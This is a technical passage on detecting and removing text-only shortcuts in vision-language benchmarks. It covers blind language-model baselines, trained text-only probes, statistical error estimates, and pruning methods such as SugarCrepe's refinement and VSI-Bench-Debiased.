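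*CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) uses an image generator, rather than likelihood matching, to edit each scene so that the foil becomes the true caption of a second, nearly identical image. Current models still make many mistakes on this task. One author reviewed every candidate and rejected those in which, for example, the edit didn't match the caption or an unrelated object had changed. Of 2,287 attempts, 511 (22%) failed. The failure rate was highest, at 41%, for edits that add or remove an object.

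## Testing the draft with models that see no image

SCoDA compared the likelihood of each foil with that of its caption during foil selection. The usual blind test makes the same comparison on a finished draft. For each item, the text to which the language model assigns the higher likelihood counts as its answer, and the builder compares the model's accuracy with chance.

The test needs no training and no images, so a builder can repeat it after every change to the draft. The result depends on how the builder computes the likelihoods, which language models they use, and how many items there are.

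### Summed and normalised likelihood

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens, c₁ to cₙ, the two usual scores are

summed log-likelihood = log P(c₁) + log P(c₂ | c₁) + … + log P(cₙ | c₁, …, cₙ₋₁)

normalised log-likelihood = summed log-likelihood / n

The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so an extra token can't raise the sum and nearly always lowers it. The summed score therefore favours shorter texts. Dividing by the number of tokens, n, removes this penalty but can favour longer texts instead.

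Suppose the caption "A dog sleeps on a sofa" has six tokens and a summed score of −18, or −3 per token. The foil "A dog sleeps on a sofa next to a cat" starts with the same six tokens, which keep their probabilities, and adds four more. If those contribute −3, −0.2, −0.8 and −4, the foil's summed score is −26, or −2.6 per token. The caption then has the higher summed score and the foil has the higher normalised score, whether or not the photograph shows a cat. The foil does well per token partly because "to" is very likely after "next".

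When foils are longer than captions, either score can reveal which text is the foil, because a blind model can also pick the text with the lower score. Blind accuracy far below chance is therefore as much of a warning as accuracy far above it.

Vision-language models can have their own length bias. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* tests this by adding a false detail to a short, true description. CLIP scored the true description higher in only 34.0% of the COCO items. A model that always picked the shorter text would get 100%, so the paper also adds a true detail to the same description and checks whether the model ranks the longer true text first, the short one second and the false one last. The paper's own model, CS-CLIP, scored 76.4% on the simple comparison and 58.2% on the ranking, where chance is about 17%. Benchmark builders whose foils add words can use the same control.

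### The audit of 17 benchmarks

Udandarao and colleagues examined 17 benchmarks in their 2025 audit. In ten, a model picks a text for an image. In two, it picks an image for a text, and five include both tasks. They used LLaMA2-13B to compare the likelihoods of captions and foils on 12 of the benchmarks, and gave detailed blind scores for SugarCrepe, VALSE and VL-CheckList.

They also trained captioning models as a second kind of baseline. Some were trained only on the captions in DataComp-1B, a web collection of captioned images, and others on both the images and the captions. They then fine-tuned a copy of each model on COCO captions. In the blind test, all of these models received only the two texts and chose between them by normalised likelihood.

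The table shows scores for the captioning model trained on images and captions, before and after fine-tuning. The CLIP column shows scores for CLIP ViT-B/32, which takes the images as input.

| Test | CLIP, with image | LLaMA2, normalised | LLaMA2, summed | Captioning model | Captioning model, tuned on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SugarCrepe, added attribute | 68.2% | 51.6% | 93.6% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
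| SugarCrepe, added object | 77.2% | 16.3% | 92.0% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| SugarCrepe, replaced attribute | 80.0% | 55.3% | 59.0% | 70.8% | 74.0% |
| SugarCrepe, replaced relation | 69.2% | 63.6% | 67.4% | 75.6% | 81.6% |
| SugarCrepe, replaced object | 90.9% | 43.2% | 46.3% | 58.5% | 71.6% |
| SugarCrepe, swapped attribute | 64.0% | 71.5% | 69.5% | 77.6% | 78.4% |
| SugarCrepe, swapped object | 61.4% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 74.0% | 74.4% |
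| SugarCrepe average | 72.9% | 52.5% | 70.9% | 79.0% | 82.4% |
| VALSE average | 64.0% | 65.4% | 63.8% | 60.7% | 62.5% |
| VL-CheckList average | 71.6% | 58.3% | 71.1% | 79.2% | 78.3% |

The best blind model beats CLIP by 9.5 points on SugarCrepe, 1.4 on VALSE and 7.6 on VL-CheckList. Most of the lead on SugarCrepe comes from the two subsets whose foils add words. On the other five subsets, the tuned captioning model averages 76.0% and CLIP 73.1%. CLIP is well ahead on replaced objects, where seeing the image evidently helps a lot.

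The effect of length is clearest on the added-object subset, where LLaMA2 scores 92.0% with the summed likelihood and 16.3% with the normalised one. The captioning models also choose by normalised likelihood but get more than 97% right, so the per-token average doesn't always favour the longer text. These models may have learned from their training data how captions usually sound and how long they usually are.

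LLaMA2's normalised average on SugarCrepe, 52.5%, is close to chance only because high scores on some subsets offset low scores on others. Benchmark builders should therefore publish blind scores for each subset.

Fine-tuning on COCO captions raised the captioning model's average score by 3.4 points on SugarCrepe and 1.8 on VALSE, and lowered it by 0.9 on VL-CheckList. This fits the sources of the captions, since SugarCrepe's and some of VALSE's come from COCO, while VL-CheckList draws on other datasets. Within VALSE, fine-tuning raised the score on FOIL-COCO items from 80.8% to 90.4% and on spatial relations from 74.4% to 82.7%. The score on swapped participants, which come from another dataset, fell from 88.1% to 80.9%. Benchmark builders who repeat this test should fine-tune on captions of photographs that are not in the benchmark, because otherwise the model may have memorized the correct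 captions.

To measure distribution asymmetry, Udandarao and colleagues subtracted the foil's summed log-likelihood from the caption's and averaged the difference over all items. The average should be about zero if captions and foils are equally likely. They found the largest differences, in either direction, on ARO, CREPE, VL-CheckList, VALSE, SugarCrepe and ColorFoil.

An average difference of zero doesn't rule out a shortcut. If a blind model scores 90 captions 1 nat above their foils and 10 captions 9 nats below, the average difference is zero, but the model gets 90% of the items right. The measure also uses the summed score, which depends on a caption's length as well as its plausibility. It is useful for describing a benchmark, but only blind accuracy shows how many items a model can pass without the image.

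Many benchmarks pair human captions with machine-written foils, so the audit recommends taking both from the same source, which addresses the cause of the asymmetry. It also recommends using several captions and foils per image. This lowers the score a model can get by guessing but leaves any bias in place. ARO's word-order tests already have four foils per caption, and blind language models still pass nearly all of their items. The audit also advises against relying on a single model to filter the items, and recommends matching several texts with several images at once.

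### Texts that serve as both caption and foil

Bexte, Horbach and Zesch (2024) combined 55 existing test sets into one benchmark, *EViL-Probe*, and measured how well a blind model does on each type of foil. They used BERT as the blind model. Because BERT doesn't read from left to right, they scored each text by hiding one token at a time and adding up the log-probabilities that BERT gave to the hidden tokens.

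| Type of foil | BERT, text only |
|---|---|
| Swapped participants | 82% |
| Nouns | 75% |
| Verbs | 75% |
| Spatial relations | 70% |
| Attributes | 66% |
| Colours | 63% |
| Numbers | 52% |
| Negation | 52% |
| Word order, image type, video frames, random captions | 50% |

The scores of 50% come from test sets in which every text is the caption of one image and a foil for another. If BERT scores "a person underneath lights" higher than "lights underneath a person", it gets one image right and the other wrong. The same is true of any model that gives each text a fixed score, so a stronger language model would do no better.

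The 52% for numbers is less reassuring. It combines seven test sets, and preferences for small and large numbers may cancel out between them.

Bexte and colleagues also show a weakness of average differences. They describe the average difference in likelihood as close to zero for every type of foil, although BERT scores up to 82%. The only clear differences appeared in two control sets where both texts are true of the image. In one of these, BERT preferred the less specific text, which is part of the longer one, so a preference for fewer tokens could explain the result.

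### Choosing the blind models

A single blind model can miss a strong shortcut, as the first one tested on FOIL-COCO did. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared four blind models on the same benchmarks. Three were the language models BART, Flan-T5 and OPT. The fourth was BLIP, a vision-language model that can write captions, which received images of random noise because it needs an image as input. The table also includes scores for the plausibility model Vera. Chance is 50% in every column.

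| Blind model | SugarCrepe, replaced | SugarCrepe, swapped | SugarCrepe, added | VL-CheckList, relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 49.5% | 49.3% | 49.5% | 85.7% |
| BART | 48.4% | 51.9% | 61.2% | 45.1% |
| Flan-T5 | 51.4% | 57.6% | 40.9% | 49.3% |
| OPT | 58.5% | 66.6% | 45.8% | 60.0% |
| BLIP, with noise images | 75.9% | 77.1% | 70.9% | 75.9% |

Vera gets 85.7% of the VL-CheckList relations right, but a builder who ran only Flan-T5 on them would have found nothing wrong. Running only Vera on SugarCrepe also reveals no problem, as Hsieh and colleagues intended when they resampled the data. BLIP does much better than Vera on SugarCrepe, probably because it has learned from image captions.

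*Whispers from the Neighbors* adds another blind baseline, which picks the candidate text that most resembles human captions of a different, randomly chosen image. It therefore favors typical caption style. This baseline and GPT-2 large reveal different weaknesses. The caption baseline scores 63.1% on SugarCrepe, where GPT-2 large scored below chance. On ARO's shuffled COCO captions, it scores 18.6%, which is about chance, while GPT-2 large is nearly always right.

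A reasonable minimum is four baselines: a simple rule, a language model that scores likelihood, a captioning model trained on the source captions or similar ones, and a current language model. The rule might be to pick the shorter text or the smaller number. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) describes pairs of yes/no questions about counting, 78.7% of which can be solved by a similarly simple rule, answering "yes" exactly when the question asks about the number one. Rewording the questions did not change that figure.

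Many current models are available only through services that don't return the likelihood of a given text. The builder can instead present the caption and the foil as options A and B, and ask the model which is more likely to describe a real photograph. Some models favour one position, so the builder should ask about each item in both orders. A model that always answers "A" then gets exactly half of its answers right. *MLLMCLIP* (2026) uses both orders when testing models on SugarCrepe, though with the images included.

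A prompted model can also use clues that likelihood doesn't capture, for example by working out how someone might have edited a caption. It may also have seen a published benchmark in training. A high score is still a warning, but the builder should check whether the same model scores lower on newly written items.

### How much a blind score can vary by luck

A blind score from a small test may differ from chance by luck. If a model guesses between two texts on N independent items, the standard error of its accuracy is

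standard error = 0.5 / √N

GPT-2 scored 58.0% on VALSE's 505 existence items, where chance is 50%. The standard error is 2.2 points, so the score is about 3.6 standard errors above chance. Guessing would produce a deviation that large, in either direction, about once in 3,000 tests. VALSE's clean coreference set has only 104 items, which gives a standard error of 4.9 points. A score of 58% there would be only 1.6 standard errors above chance, and guessing would produce a deviation that large about once in 10 tests.

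Detecting a small bias takes many items. If chance is 50%, a score of 52% is two standard errors above chance only when the test has at least 2,500 items. Even with 2,500 items, a model whose true accuracy is 52% would score below 52% about half the time. A chance-level score on a small subset is therefore weak evidence that the subset is free of bias.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent, which they often are not. The benchmark of Delisle and Perona has 1,776 items drawn from only 80 scenes, and items from the same scene share much of their wording. A blind model's successes will therefore tend to cluster by scene, which makes the true uncertainty larger than the formula gives. *Whispers from the Neighbors* deals with this kind of problem by resampling whole images, with all their captions, 1,000 times and measuring how much the results vary. Builders can do the same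 with scenes or templates.

Running many blind tests also produces some striking results by luck. The audit of VALSE has six blind baselines and 11 subsets, which gives 66 scores. Even if every model had guessed, we would expect about three scores to fall outside the 95% range. A deviation is more convincing than a single high score if it appears with several unrelated models or recurs on new items made in the same way.

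*Video-Index* (2026) compares a model's blind and sighted answers on the same items with McNemar's test, which uses only the items where exactly one of the two answers is correct. Suppose a model gets 60 items right only with the image and 40 right only without it. If the image made no difference, we would expect about 50 of these 100 items in each group, with a standard error of five. The observed 60 is two standard errors above 50, which is only moderate evidence that the image helped.

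### Comparing blind scores with current models

CLIP ViT-B/32, the sighted model in the audit, dates from 2021. If a blind model matches it, the text may reveal many of the answers, or CLIP may make poor use of the image. Sbrolli and colleagues provide an example of the second case. On their two-object colour swaps against a white background, a CLIP model of this size beat the blind score for two-object swaps by only about four points. The text revealed almost nothing about the answers, and newer models could use the images well. With the images, Gemma 3 scored 88.3% and InternVL3-14B scored 90.3%.

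Comparing the same model's scores with noise and with the real images is more informative. In Lin and colleagues, BLIP's likelihood scores on SugarCrepe's swaps rise from 77.1% with noise to 91.0% with the real images, a gain of about 14 points. On ARO's relations, they rise only 1.5 points, from 87.6% to 89.1%. CLIP's scores on the same tests, 63.3% and 59.0%, would not reveal this difference.

Blind runs of foil tests in 2026 have mostly used older or smaller language models. *Whispers from the Neighbors* and *Where Does Composition Break?* both used versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Sbrolli and colleagues used Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, which stayed near chance on their harder tests. It scored 17.4% on three-object swaps, where chance is 16.7%.

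*HumanVQA* (2026) tested a range of newer models, including GPT and Gemini models, on 960 benchmark questions with and without the images. For the test without images, models that accept text-only prompts received no image, and the others received a plain grey one. The models scored between 49% and 60% without the images and between 57% and 94% with them.

*Video-Index* tested Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 on video questions, giving them only the text. It reports a blind score of 56.7% on the benchmark Video-MME. Adding a single frame left the score at 56.7%, and 32 frames raised it to 70.2%. The gap between the blind and full scores can therefore look acceptable even when a single frame doesn't improve the score.

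These scores don't transfer to foil tests, because a multiple-choice question offers different clues from a caption and its foil. On VALSE's coreference items, LLaMA2-13B used clues that GPT-1 and GPT-2 did not. Older models' blind scores on VALSE and SugarCrepe are therefore best read as lower limits on what a current model could score from the text alone.

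## Training a text-only probe on the test's own items

Even a current language model can miss a text shortcut that exists only in one benchmark. VSI-Bench, for example, has 5,130 questions about videos of indoor scenes, most of them generated by software from templates. To avoid trivial cases, its counting questions leave out objects that appear only once. As a result, "2" is the correct answer to 53% of them, according to *ReVSI* (2026), which rebuilds the benchmark. A model is unlikely to favor "2" so strongly without having seen the answers, but it can easily learn to by training on a few hundred of these questions with their answers.

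Brown and colleagues designed the Test-set Stress-Test to find such patterns before a benchmark is released. The builder trains a text-only model, called the probe, on part of the benchmark and measures how well it answers the rest.

### Five folds and two scores

The procedure has four steps:

1. The builder divides the questions at random into five groups, called folds.
2. A language model trains on the questions, answer options and correct answers of four folds, without the images. Brown and colleagues use Qwen2-7B and train it with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.
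3. The trained model answers the questions in the fifth fold.
4. The builder goes back to the original model and repeats steps 2 and 3 until every fold has been the fifth one once.

Every question then has a score from a model that did not train on it. For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability the model gives the correct option. For a numerical question, it is the mean relative accuracy, which compares the answer's percentage error with ten limits, from 50% down to 5%, and awards a tenth of a point for each limit the error stays below. If the correct number is 3, the answer "2" is 33% off and earns 0.4 points. This partial credit is why always answering "2" scores 62% on VSI-Bench's counting questions, although only 53% of the correct answers are "2".

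The average over all questions is the benchmark's score. The whole procedure takes about 36 minutes for VSI-Bench on one H200 graphics processor.

### Why the untrained score matters

A high score can come from world knowledge as well as from the benchmark's own patterns. To separate the two, Brown and colleagues run the same model without the extra training and subtract:

gain = score after training on the other folds − score before training

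Suppose the model's probability for the correct option on one question rises from 80% before training to 85% after. On another question, it rises from 25% to 85%. After training, the model can predict both answers from the text alone, but only the second required learning from the benchmark.

The gain in accuracy after training partly reflects the model learning to answer in the expected format. CV-Bench asks multiple-choice questions about counts, positions, depth and distance in images. Before training, Qwen2-7B began many of its answers with a word instead of an option letter. Brown and colleagues gave these answers the credit expected from guessing and found a gain of 13.1 points. The gain would have been 18.4 points if they had counted those answers as wrong.

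### Results on five benchmarks

The table shows Qwen2-7B's scores before and after training. Brown and colleagues calculated the gains from unrounded scores. GPT-4o's scores are the share of multiple-choice questions it answered correctly without images, so they are not directly comparable with those in the other columns.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain | GPT-4o, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
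| VSI-Bench, all questions | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | – |
| VSI-Bench, numerical | 24.0 | 46.0 | +21.9 | – |
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice | 25.5 | 39.1 | +13.6 | 34.0% |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8% |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | – |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6% |
| MMMU, multiple choice | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3% |

In an ordinary blind test, MMStar and VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions look equally safe, because Qwen2-7B scores about 25 on both before training. With training, the probe gains 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar, whose builders had already removed questions that language models could answer without the image.

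MMMU shows the opposite pattern. GPT-4o's blind score was higher on MMMU than on any other benchmark in the table, but training on the test's items didn't improve Qwen2-7B's score. Brown and colleagues also compared three sizes of the vision-language model LLaVA-OneVision. Blind scores rose with the size of its language model on MMMU but stayed flat on VSI-Bench, which also suggests that MMMU's shortcuts are mostly knowledge-based. A larger model has more factual knowledge, but that doesn't include how often the answer on VSI-Bench is "2".

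However, the result for MMMU depends on the scoring rule. If the builder counts correct answers instead of averaging probabilities, the gain is 5.4 points, about the same as on MMStar. The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model gives the correct options of three questions probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% before training, and 40%, 40% and 10% after. The average falls from 33% to 30%, but the model may now rank the correct option first on two questions instead of one. Builders should report both measures.

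### What the probe can learn

CV-Bench's depth questions ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and bookcases in none of the 42 that mention them. This may be because people photograph books at close range, while bookcases stand against a wall. A model that learns these two patterns can answer nearly all of the questions about books and bookcases without the image.

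The language-model probe doesn't show which clues it used, so Brown and colleagues built a second probe, a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Its inputs are features the researchers chose by hand, such as the object's category or how often each option is correct in the training folds, rather than the text of the question. It trains in seconds on an ordinary processor. It scored 43.0% on VSI-Bench, compared with 34.0% for always giving the most frequent answer to each type of question.

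On object-size questions, the category's average size in the training folds (on a logarithmic scale) had a feature importance of 0.968 out of 1 in the forest. The forest was mostly predicting the typical size of each kind of object, and it scored 61.4%, compared with 29.9% for always giving the most frequent answer. Typical size is nearly always a good answer for dishwashers, which average 90.4 cm in VSI-Bench with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm, but ceiling lights are much harder to guess because they average 71.8 cm with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm.

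A language model may have learned how big dishwashers are before it is trained on the test items. The random forest starts without that knowledge, so it has no untrained score to subtract from its trained score, and it can't show whether a shortcut comes from general knowledge or from patterns in the benchmark.

Hand-made features can also leak the answer. Brown and colleagues excluded features that look up how often a question's own correct answer occurs in the training folds, because calculating them requires knowing that answer. In a foil test, a feature such as "the caption's word is more common than the foil's word" has the same problem, because it depends on knowing which sentence is the caption. The builder should instead calculate the word's frequency for sentence A and sentence B separately. To check for leaks, the builder can shuffle the correct answers in the fifth fold and confirm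 that none of that fold's feature values change.

### Applying the method to a foil set

Suppose a draft has 1,000 photographs with two items each. The builder divides the photographs, not the sentences, into five folds of 200. The probe then trains on 1,600 items at a time and answers the other 400.

If the builder divided the sentences instead, a caption could be in the training folds while its foil was in the fifth. The probe would have learned that a nearly identical sentence is a caption, so it might classify the foil as one too, and its score would be too low. If two items share a caption but are in different folds, the probe can recognize the caption from training, and its score will be too high. Keeping everything from one photograph in the same fold prevents both errors.

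Brown and colleagues kept all VSI-Bench questions about the same scene in one fold. This lowered the random forest's score from 43.0% to 38.8%, mostly because questions about the order in which objects appear share answers within a scene. The language-model probe's gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so most of what it had learned applied to new scenes.

For each item, the probe should receive the caption and the foil as options A and B, in both orders, and choose the caption, because a probe that reads single sentences can't learn rules about pairs, such as "on" being correct whenever the alternative is "under". The item's score is the probability the probe gives the caption, averaged over the two orders. If the mean score is 56% before training on the test's items and 71% after, the text already favoured the captions slightly, and patterns in the test added 15 points.

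The random label swaps used to check word counts also work here. The builder retrains the probe after each swap, and the score with the real labels should be clearly outside the range of scores from these runs.

A trained probe can also score below chance because the test is well balanced. Suppose 100 items pair "on" with "under", and each word is correct in 50 of them. If one of five folds contains 12 items with "on" correct and 8 with "under" correct, the other four contain 38 and 42. A probe trained on those four that learns to prefer "under" then gets only 8 of the remaining 20 right. This low score comes from how the items were divided into folds, and a tested model can't exploit it. The builder can avoid it by dividing each word pair's items so that every fold has the same proportion of each correct answer.

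He and Chen used a similar design for their text-only classifiers of unanswerable questions, with five folds grouped by image and three repetitions. The 54.0% accuracy on UNK-VQA is not evidence of a shortcut, because always answering "unanswerable" would score 54.3%. A foil set avoids this imbalance because each item has one caption and one foil, so the two classes have equal numbers.

The chance-level result on He and Chen's own benchmark, VAD-R, does not rule out text shortcuts. The test set has only 300 questions, so the classifier trained on about 240 at a time, which may be too few to learn a weak pattern.

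### What a probe can miss

Like other blind scores, the probe's score is only a lower bound, and it misses shortcuts that combine the text with something in the image.

The gain can also be too small if the language model's earlier training included the benchmark or others like it. The model may already have learned the patterns, which would then raise its score both before and after training on the test items, so subtracting one score from the other would hide their effect. Asadi and colleagues found that just mentioning a dataset's name raised models' accuracy, which suggests that some models have learned the patterns of particular datasets.

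Different probes also flag different questions. When Brown and colleagues replaced Qwen2-7B with LLaMA-3-8B, only about 60% of the 1,000 questions with the largest gains were the same. Overall gains from repeated runs with Qwen2-7B ranged from about 13 to 18 points on CV-Bench but hardly varied on VSI-Bench.

### Whether models learn these patterns in practice

The probe trains on correct answers from the benchmark, which a model under test should never see. A large gain therefore shows that a pattern is learnable, but not that any tested model has learned it.

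To find out whether models could learn the patterns without those answers, Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 new questions from VSI-Bench's templates, using different scenes. They fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, a video model, on these questions and their videos. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the videos, from 36.7 to 57.1, and by 18.8 points without them, from 25.9 to 44.7. That last score is close to the probe's 42.7, although this model had never trained on the benchmark's own answers.

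A text-only probe can beat experts without training on the test's own items. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public training questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On the hidden test set, it outscored all the leading multimodal models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

The nearly equal gains on VSI-Bench don't prove that LLaVA-Video-7B ignored the videos, because it might have learned to answer the same questions in two ways. *ReVSI* provides more direct evidence that models trained for spatial reasoning rely on learned answers. It removed every frame that showed the object in question, so the correct count was always zero. Six models fine-tuned for spatial reasoning scored between 0% and 8%. Two of the general models they were built from, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-Video-7B, scored 55.8% and 47.7%, and people scored 100%.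 Most of the fine-tuned models had trained on data made in the same way as VSI-Bench, which presumably contained few or no zeros.

Fine-tuning also helped much less when the questions changed. One of the six, VST-7B, scored 72.0% on VSI-Bench's counting questions, while the model it was built from scored 36.8%. On the rebuilt questions, VST-7B scored 35.4% and the original model scored 36.9%. The rebuilt set's answers are spread more evenly across numbers, but the set also corrects wrong answers and includes harder questions, so the learned preference for "2" may explain only part of the difference.

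Some models trained on such data use the visual input. *Cambrian-S* (2025) introduces a video model trained for spatial reasoning. In Brown and colleagues' tests on VSI-Bench, the model had the highest score of seven models without the videos, 46.9, but scored 66.1 with them. After they removed many of the guessable questions, its score with the videos fell by about eight points, but it still outperformed proprietary models.

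*Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) compares two models on MindCube, a test of reasoning about a scene from a few views. A model fine-tuned on MindCube's training questions scored 51.7 with the images and 50.7 without them. SenseNova-SI, trained on a much broader collection of spatial data, scored 85.6 with the images and 52.5 without them. The two models did about equally well from the text alone, but only SenseNova-SI gained much from the images.

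## Removing the items that text gives away

Blind tests and trained probes score each item by how easily its text reveals the answer. Deleting the items with the highest scores can replace one bias with another, so the builder also has to balance the items that remain. Suppose the text of a foil test reveals nothing, and a blind model with arbitrary preferences gets half of the items right. If the builder deletes that half, the blind model scores 0% on the rest, and a model with the opposite preferences scores 100% without seeing an image.

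### SugarCrepe's adversarial refinement

Hsieh and colleagues balanced SugarCrepe with the plausibility model Vera and the grammar scorer. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. For each item, subtract the foil's score from the caption's score, once for each scorer. This gives two gaps between −1 and 1. A positive gap means that the scorer prefers the caption.
2. Draw a grid of 100 × 100 cells with Vera's gap on one axis and the grammar gap on the other, and place each item in its cell.
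3. Match each cell with the one on the opposite side of the centre, where both gaps have the same size but the opposite sign.
4. Keep every item in the emptier cell of each pair, and draw an equally large random sample from the fuller one.

Suppose one cell holds 40 items with a Vera gap between 0.02 and 0.04 and a grammar gap between −0.06 and −0.04. Its mirror cell, with Vera gaps between −0.04 and −0.02 and grammar gaps between 0.04 and 0.06, holds 10. Across these 50 items, Vera picks the caption 40 times (80%) and the grammar scorer 10 times (20%). The algorithm keeps all 10 items in the mirror cell and a random 10 of the 40, so each scorer gets 10 of the remaining 20 right. It removes the other 30 items, although none was faulty on its own. If the mirror cell had been empty, it would have removed all 40.

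The gaps should match in size as well as direction. If Vera had large gaps when it was right and small ones when it was wrong, a blind model could follow Vera on the large gaps and do the opposite on the small ones. Mirrored cells prevent both this strategy and rules that combine the two scores, except for what a model could gain from tiny differences within a cell. On the finished benchmark, the grammar scorer gets 50.0% on each of the seven subsets, and Vera gets between 49.2% and 49.6%.

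### Scorers that the refinement did not use

The algorithm's guarantee applies only to the scorers used in the refinement. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that models might exploit clues other than implausible or ungrammatical foils. Udandarao and colleagues tested this by running four text-only models on SugarCrepe: the grammar scorer from the refinement, two models from the same family trained on the paraphrase-recognition datasets MRPC and QQP, and the language model Flan-T5-XL.

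| Text-only model | Added objects | Replaced relations | Average of seven subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar scorer used in the refinement | 46.2% | 53.1% | 52.7% |
| Same family, trained on MRPC | 88.5% | 63.6% | 67.8% |
| Same family, trained on QQP | 96.6% | 63.1% | 68.5% |
| Flan-T5-XL | 97.2% | 74.0% | 79.5% |

Length probably explains much of the success on added objects, because those foils are always longer than the correct caption and the refinement did not balance length. But the three new models also beat chance on replaced relations, where the foils add no new object. Lin and colleagues found that a Flan-T5 model scored only 41% to 58% on SugarCrepe's three kinds of foil, so the result for Flan-T5-XL may depend on the model's size or on how the researchers computed its scores.

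A builder could balance more scorers at once, but the grid quickly becomes too sparse. With three scorers, a grid of the same fineness would have a million cells, and most items would have an empty mirror cell. *Where Does Composition Break?* balances three scorers without a grid in its benchmark, SCoDA. It repeatedly removes the 1% or so of questions that push the scorers furthest from chance, until every rate is within two percentage points or two standard errors of its target.

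Even so, they lost most of their data. Of the questions that compare full captions with their parts, they kept 45% of those about objects and attributes, 31% of those about objects and relations, and 27% of those that combined all three. The losses were large partly because each caption had to be kept or removed together with its parts. The near-chance scores after balancing also come from the same three scorers, not an independent one.

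### Pruning in rounds

AFLite, a method from 2020, filters a dataset in rounds. In each round, as Brown and colleagues describe it, classifiers train on some of the items and predict the answers to the others. The method then drops the items whose answers the classifiers predict most reliably. The WinoGrande team used AFLite on their set of pronoun puzzles to remove items whose wording gave away the answer.

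AFLite's classifiers usually take the whole input. On an image benchmark, filtering with them would also remove items that are easy for a model with good visual ability. Brown and colleagues adapted the method to use only text-based scores and called it Iterative Bias Pruning. The builder sets the total number of items to remove, the number to remove per round, and a score below which an item counts as safe. In each round, the probe scores all remaining items, and the builder removes those with the highest scores. The process stops when the builder reaches the removal limit or no score is above the safe level.

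The repeated scoring prevents the builder from removing too many items of one kind. Suppose 100 items pair "on" with "under", and "on" is correct in 60 of them. A probe that has learned to prefer "on" gives those 60 items the highest scores. If the builder removes 50 of them at once, "under" is correct in 40 of the 50 remaining items, and the new shortcut is stronger than the old one. If the builder removes ten at a time, each word is correct in 40 items after two rounds. A newly trained probe then gains nothing by preferring either word, so the items' scores fall and the removals stop.

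### Why random removal is the right comparison

Brown and colleagues judge whether pruning has improved a benchmark by measuring the vision-blind gap, which is a model's score with the image minus its score without it. A wider gap suggests that the remaining items depend more on the image. But removing items can also change the gap by chance, so they compare each pruned set with randomly pruned sets of the same size.

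Their experiment on MMMU shows why this is necessary. They removed the 100 multiple-choice questions on which training had most improved the probe's score, and LLaVA-OneVision-7B's gap rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points. But 1,000 random removals of 100 questions gave gaps between 4.6 and 8.8 points, so the pruning did no better than random removal. This fits the earlier finding that MMMU contains few patterns for a probe to learn.

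Removing the questions with the highest probe scores always lowers the average, so a lower average doesn't by itself show that the remaining questions depend more on visual input. In one run on VSI-Bench, Brown and colleagues ranked the multiple-choice and numerical questions separately and removed 1,000 in total. The average probe score on the remaining numerical questions fell from 42% after the first 200 removals to 33% at the end. But the vision-blind gap of a fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B was still 12.4 points, the same as before pruning and almost the same as the 12.2 points after random removal.

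Random removal doesn't control for every effect of selection. If the builder deletes every item that a model gets right without the image, that model's blind score falls to zero and the gap between its blind score and its score with the image widens, even if it was only guessing. The builder should therefore measure the gap with models that weren't used to choose the items.

### VSI-Bench-Debiased

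Brown and colleagues got their best result with handwritten filters for each type of question. These filters use only statistics about the answers, such as how close an object's size is to the average for its category. The filters removed 2,768 of VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions (54%), and the researchers released the rest as VSI-Bench-Debiased.

The table shows how LLaVA-Video-7B scored after fine-tuning on 10,000 questions of the same kind. The automated pruning in the third row ranked questions within each type.

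| Version of VSI-Bench | With video | Without video | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Hand-written filters, 54% removed | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |
| Automated pruning, 54% removed | – | – | 14.1 to 14.7 |
| Random removal, 54% removed | – | – | 12.4 |

The random figure is the average of ten removals with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so chance can't explain the 16.7. The gap for Cambrian-S, another model with a high blind score, similarly widened from 19.2 to 26.0 points with the hand-written filters, but only to 19.4 after random removal. For the other five models, the change ranged from a decrease of 0.5 points to an increase of 2.2. Their blind scores were lower to begin with, so removing the shortcuts had less room to reduce them.

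The filters left some shortcuts in place. On the debiased set, fine-tuning still raises LLaVA-Video-7B's score by 11.7 points without the videos, about two-thirds of the 17.4-point gain with the videos. Brown and colleagues did not retrain their probe on the pruned set, and they warn that pruning may have created new patterns in the answers.

The filters also changed the mix of questions. They removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. The medium questions fell from 7% of the benchmark to 2%, while the easy ones rose from 4% to 9%. Overall scores on the two versions therefore measure somewhat different skills, and Brown and colleagues advise against treating the debiased set as a replacement for the original. Removing the same share of every question type avoids this problem. The version of the automated pruning that did this had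 a gap of 14.1 points, at the lower end of the range in the table.

### Deleting questions that blind models answer correctly

A simpler filter, which needs no trained probe, is to run language models on the questions without the images and discard the questions they answer correctly. The MMStar team did this, then chose the final 1,500 questions by hand. The team behind MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, also began by removing questions that text-only models could answer. These filters may miss patterns that a model learns only by training on the benchmark, as the trained probe's small gain on MMStar suggests.

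The largest filter of this kind is in DatBench, a collection of 33 cleaned datasets from the company DatologyAI. Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, ran 27 vision-language models on the questions without the images. They removed each question that too many models answered correctly, a total of 254,146 out of 471,120 (54%). The share removed ranged from 16% for diagrams and tables to 72% for general questions about images.

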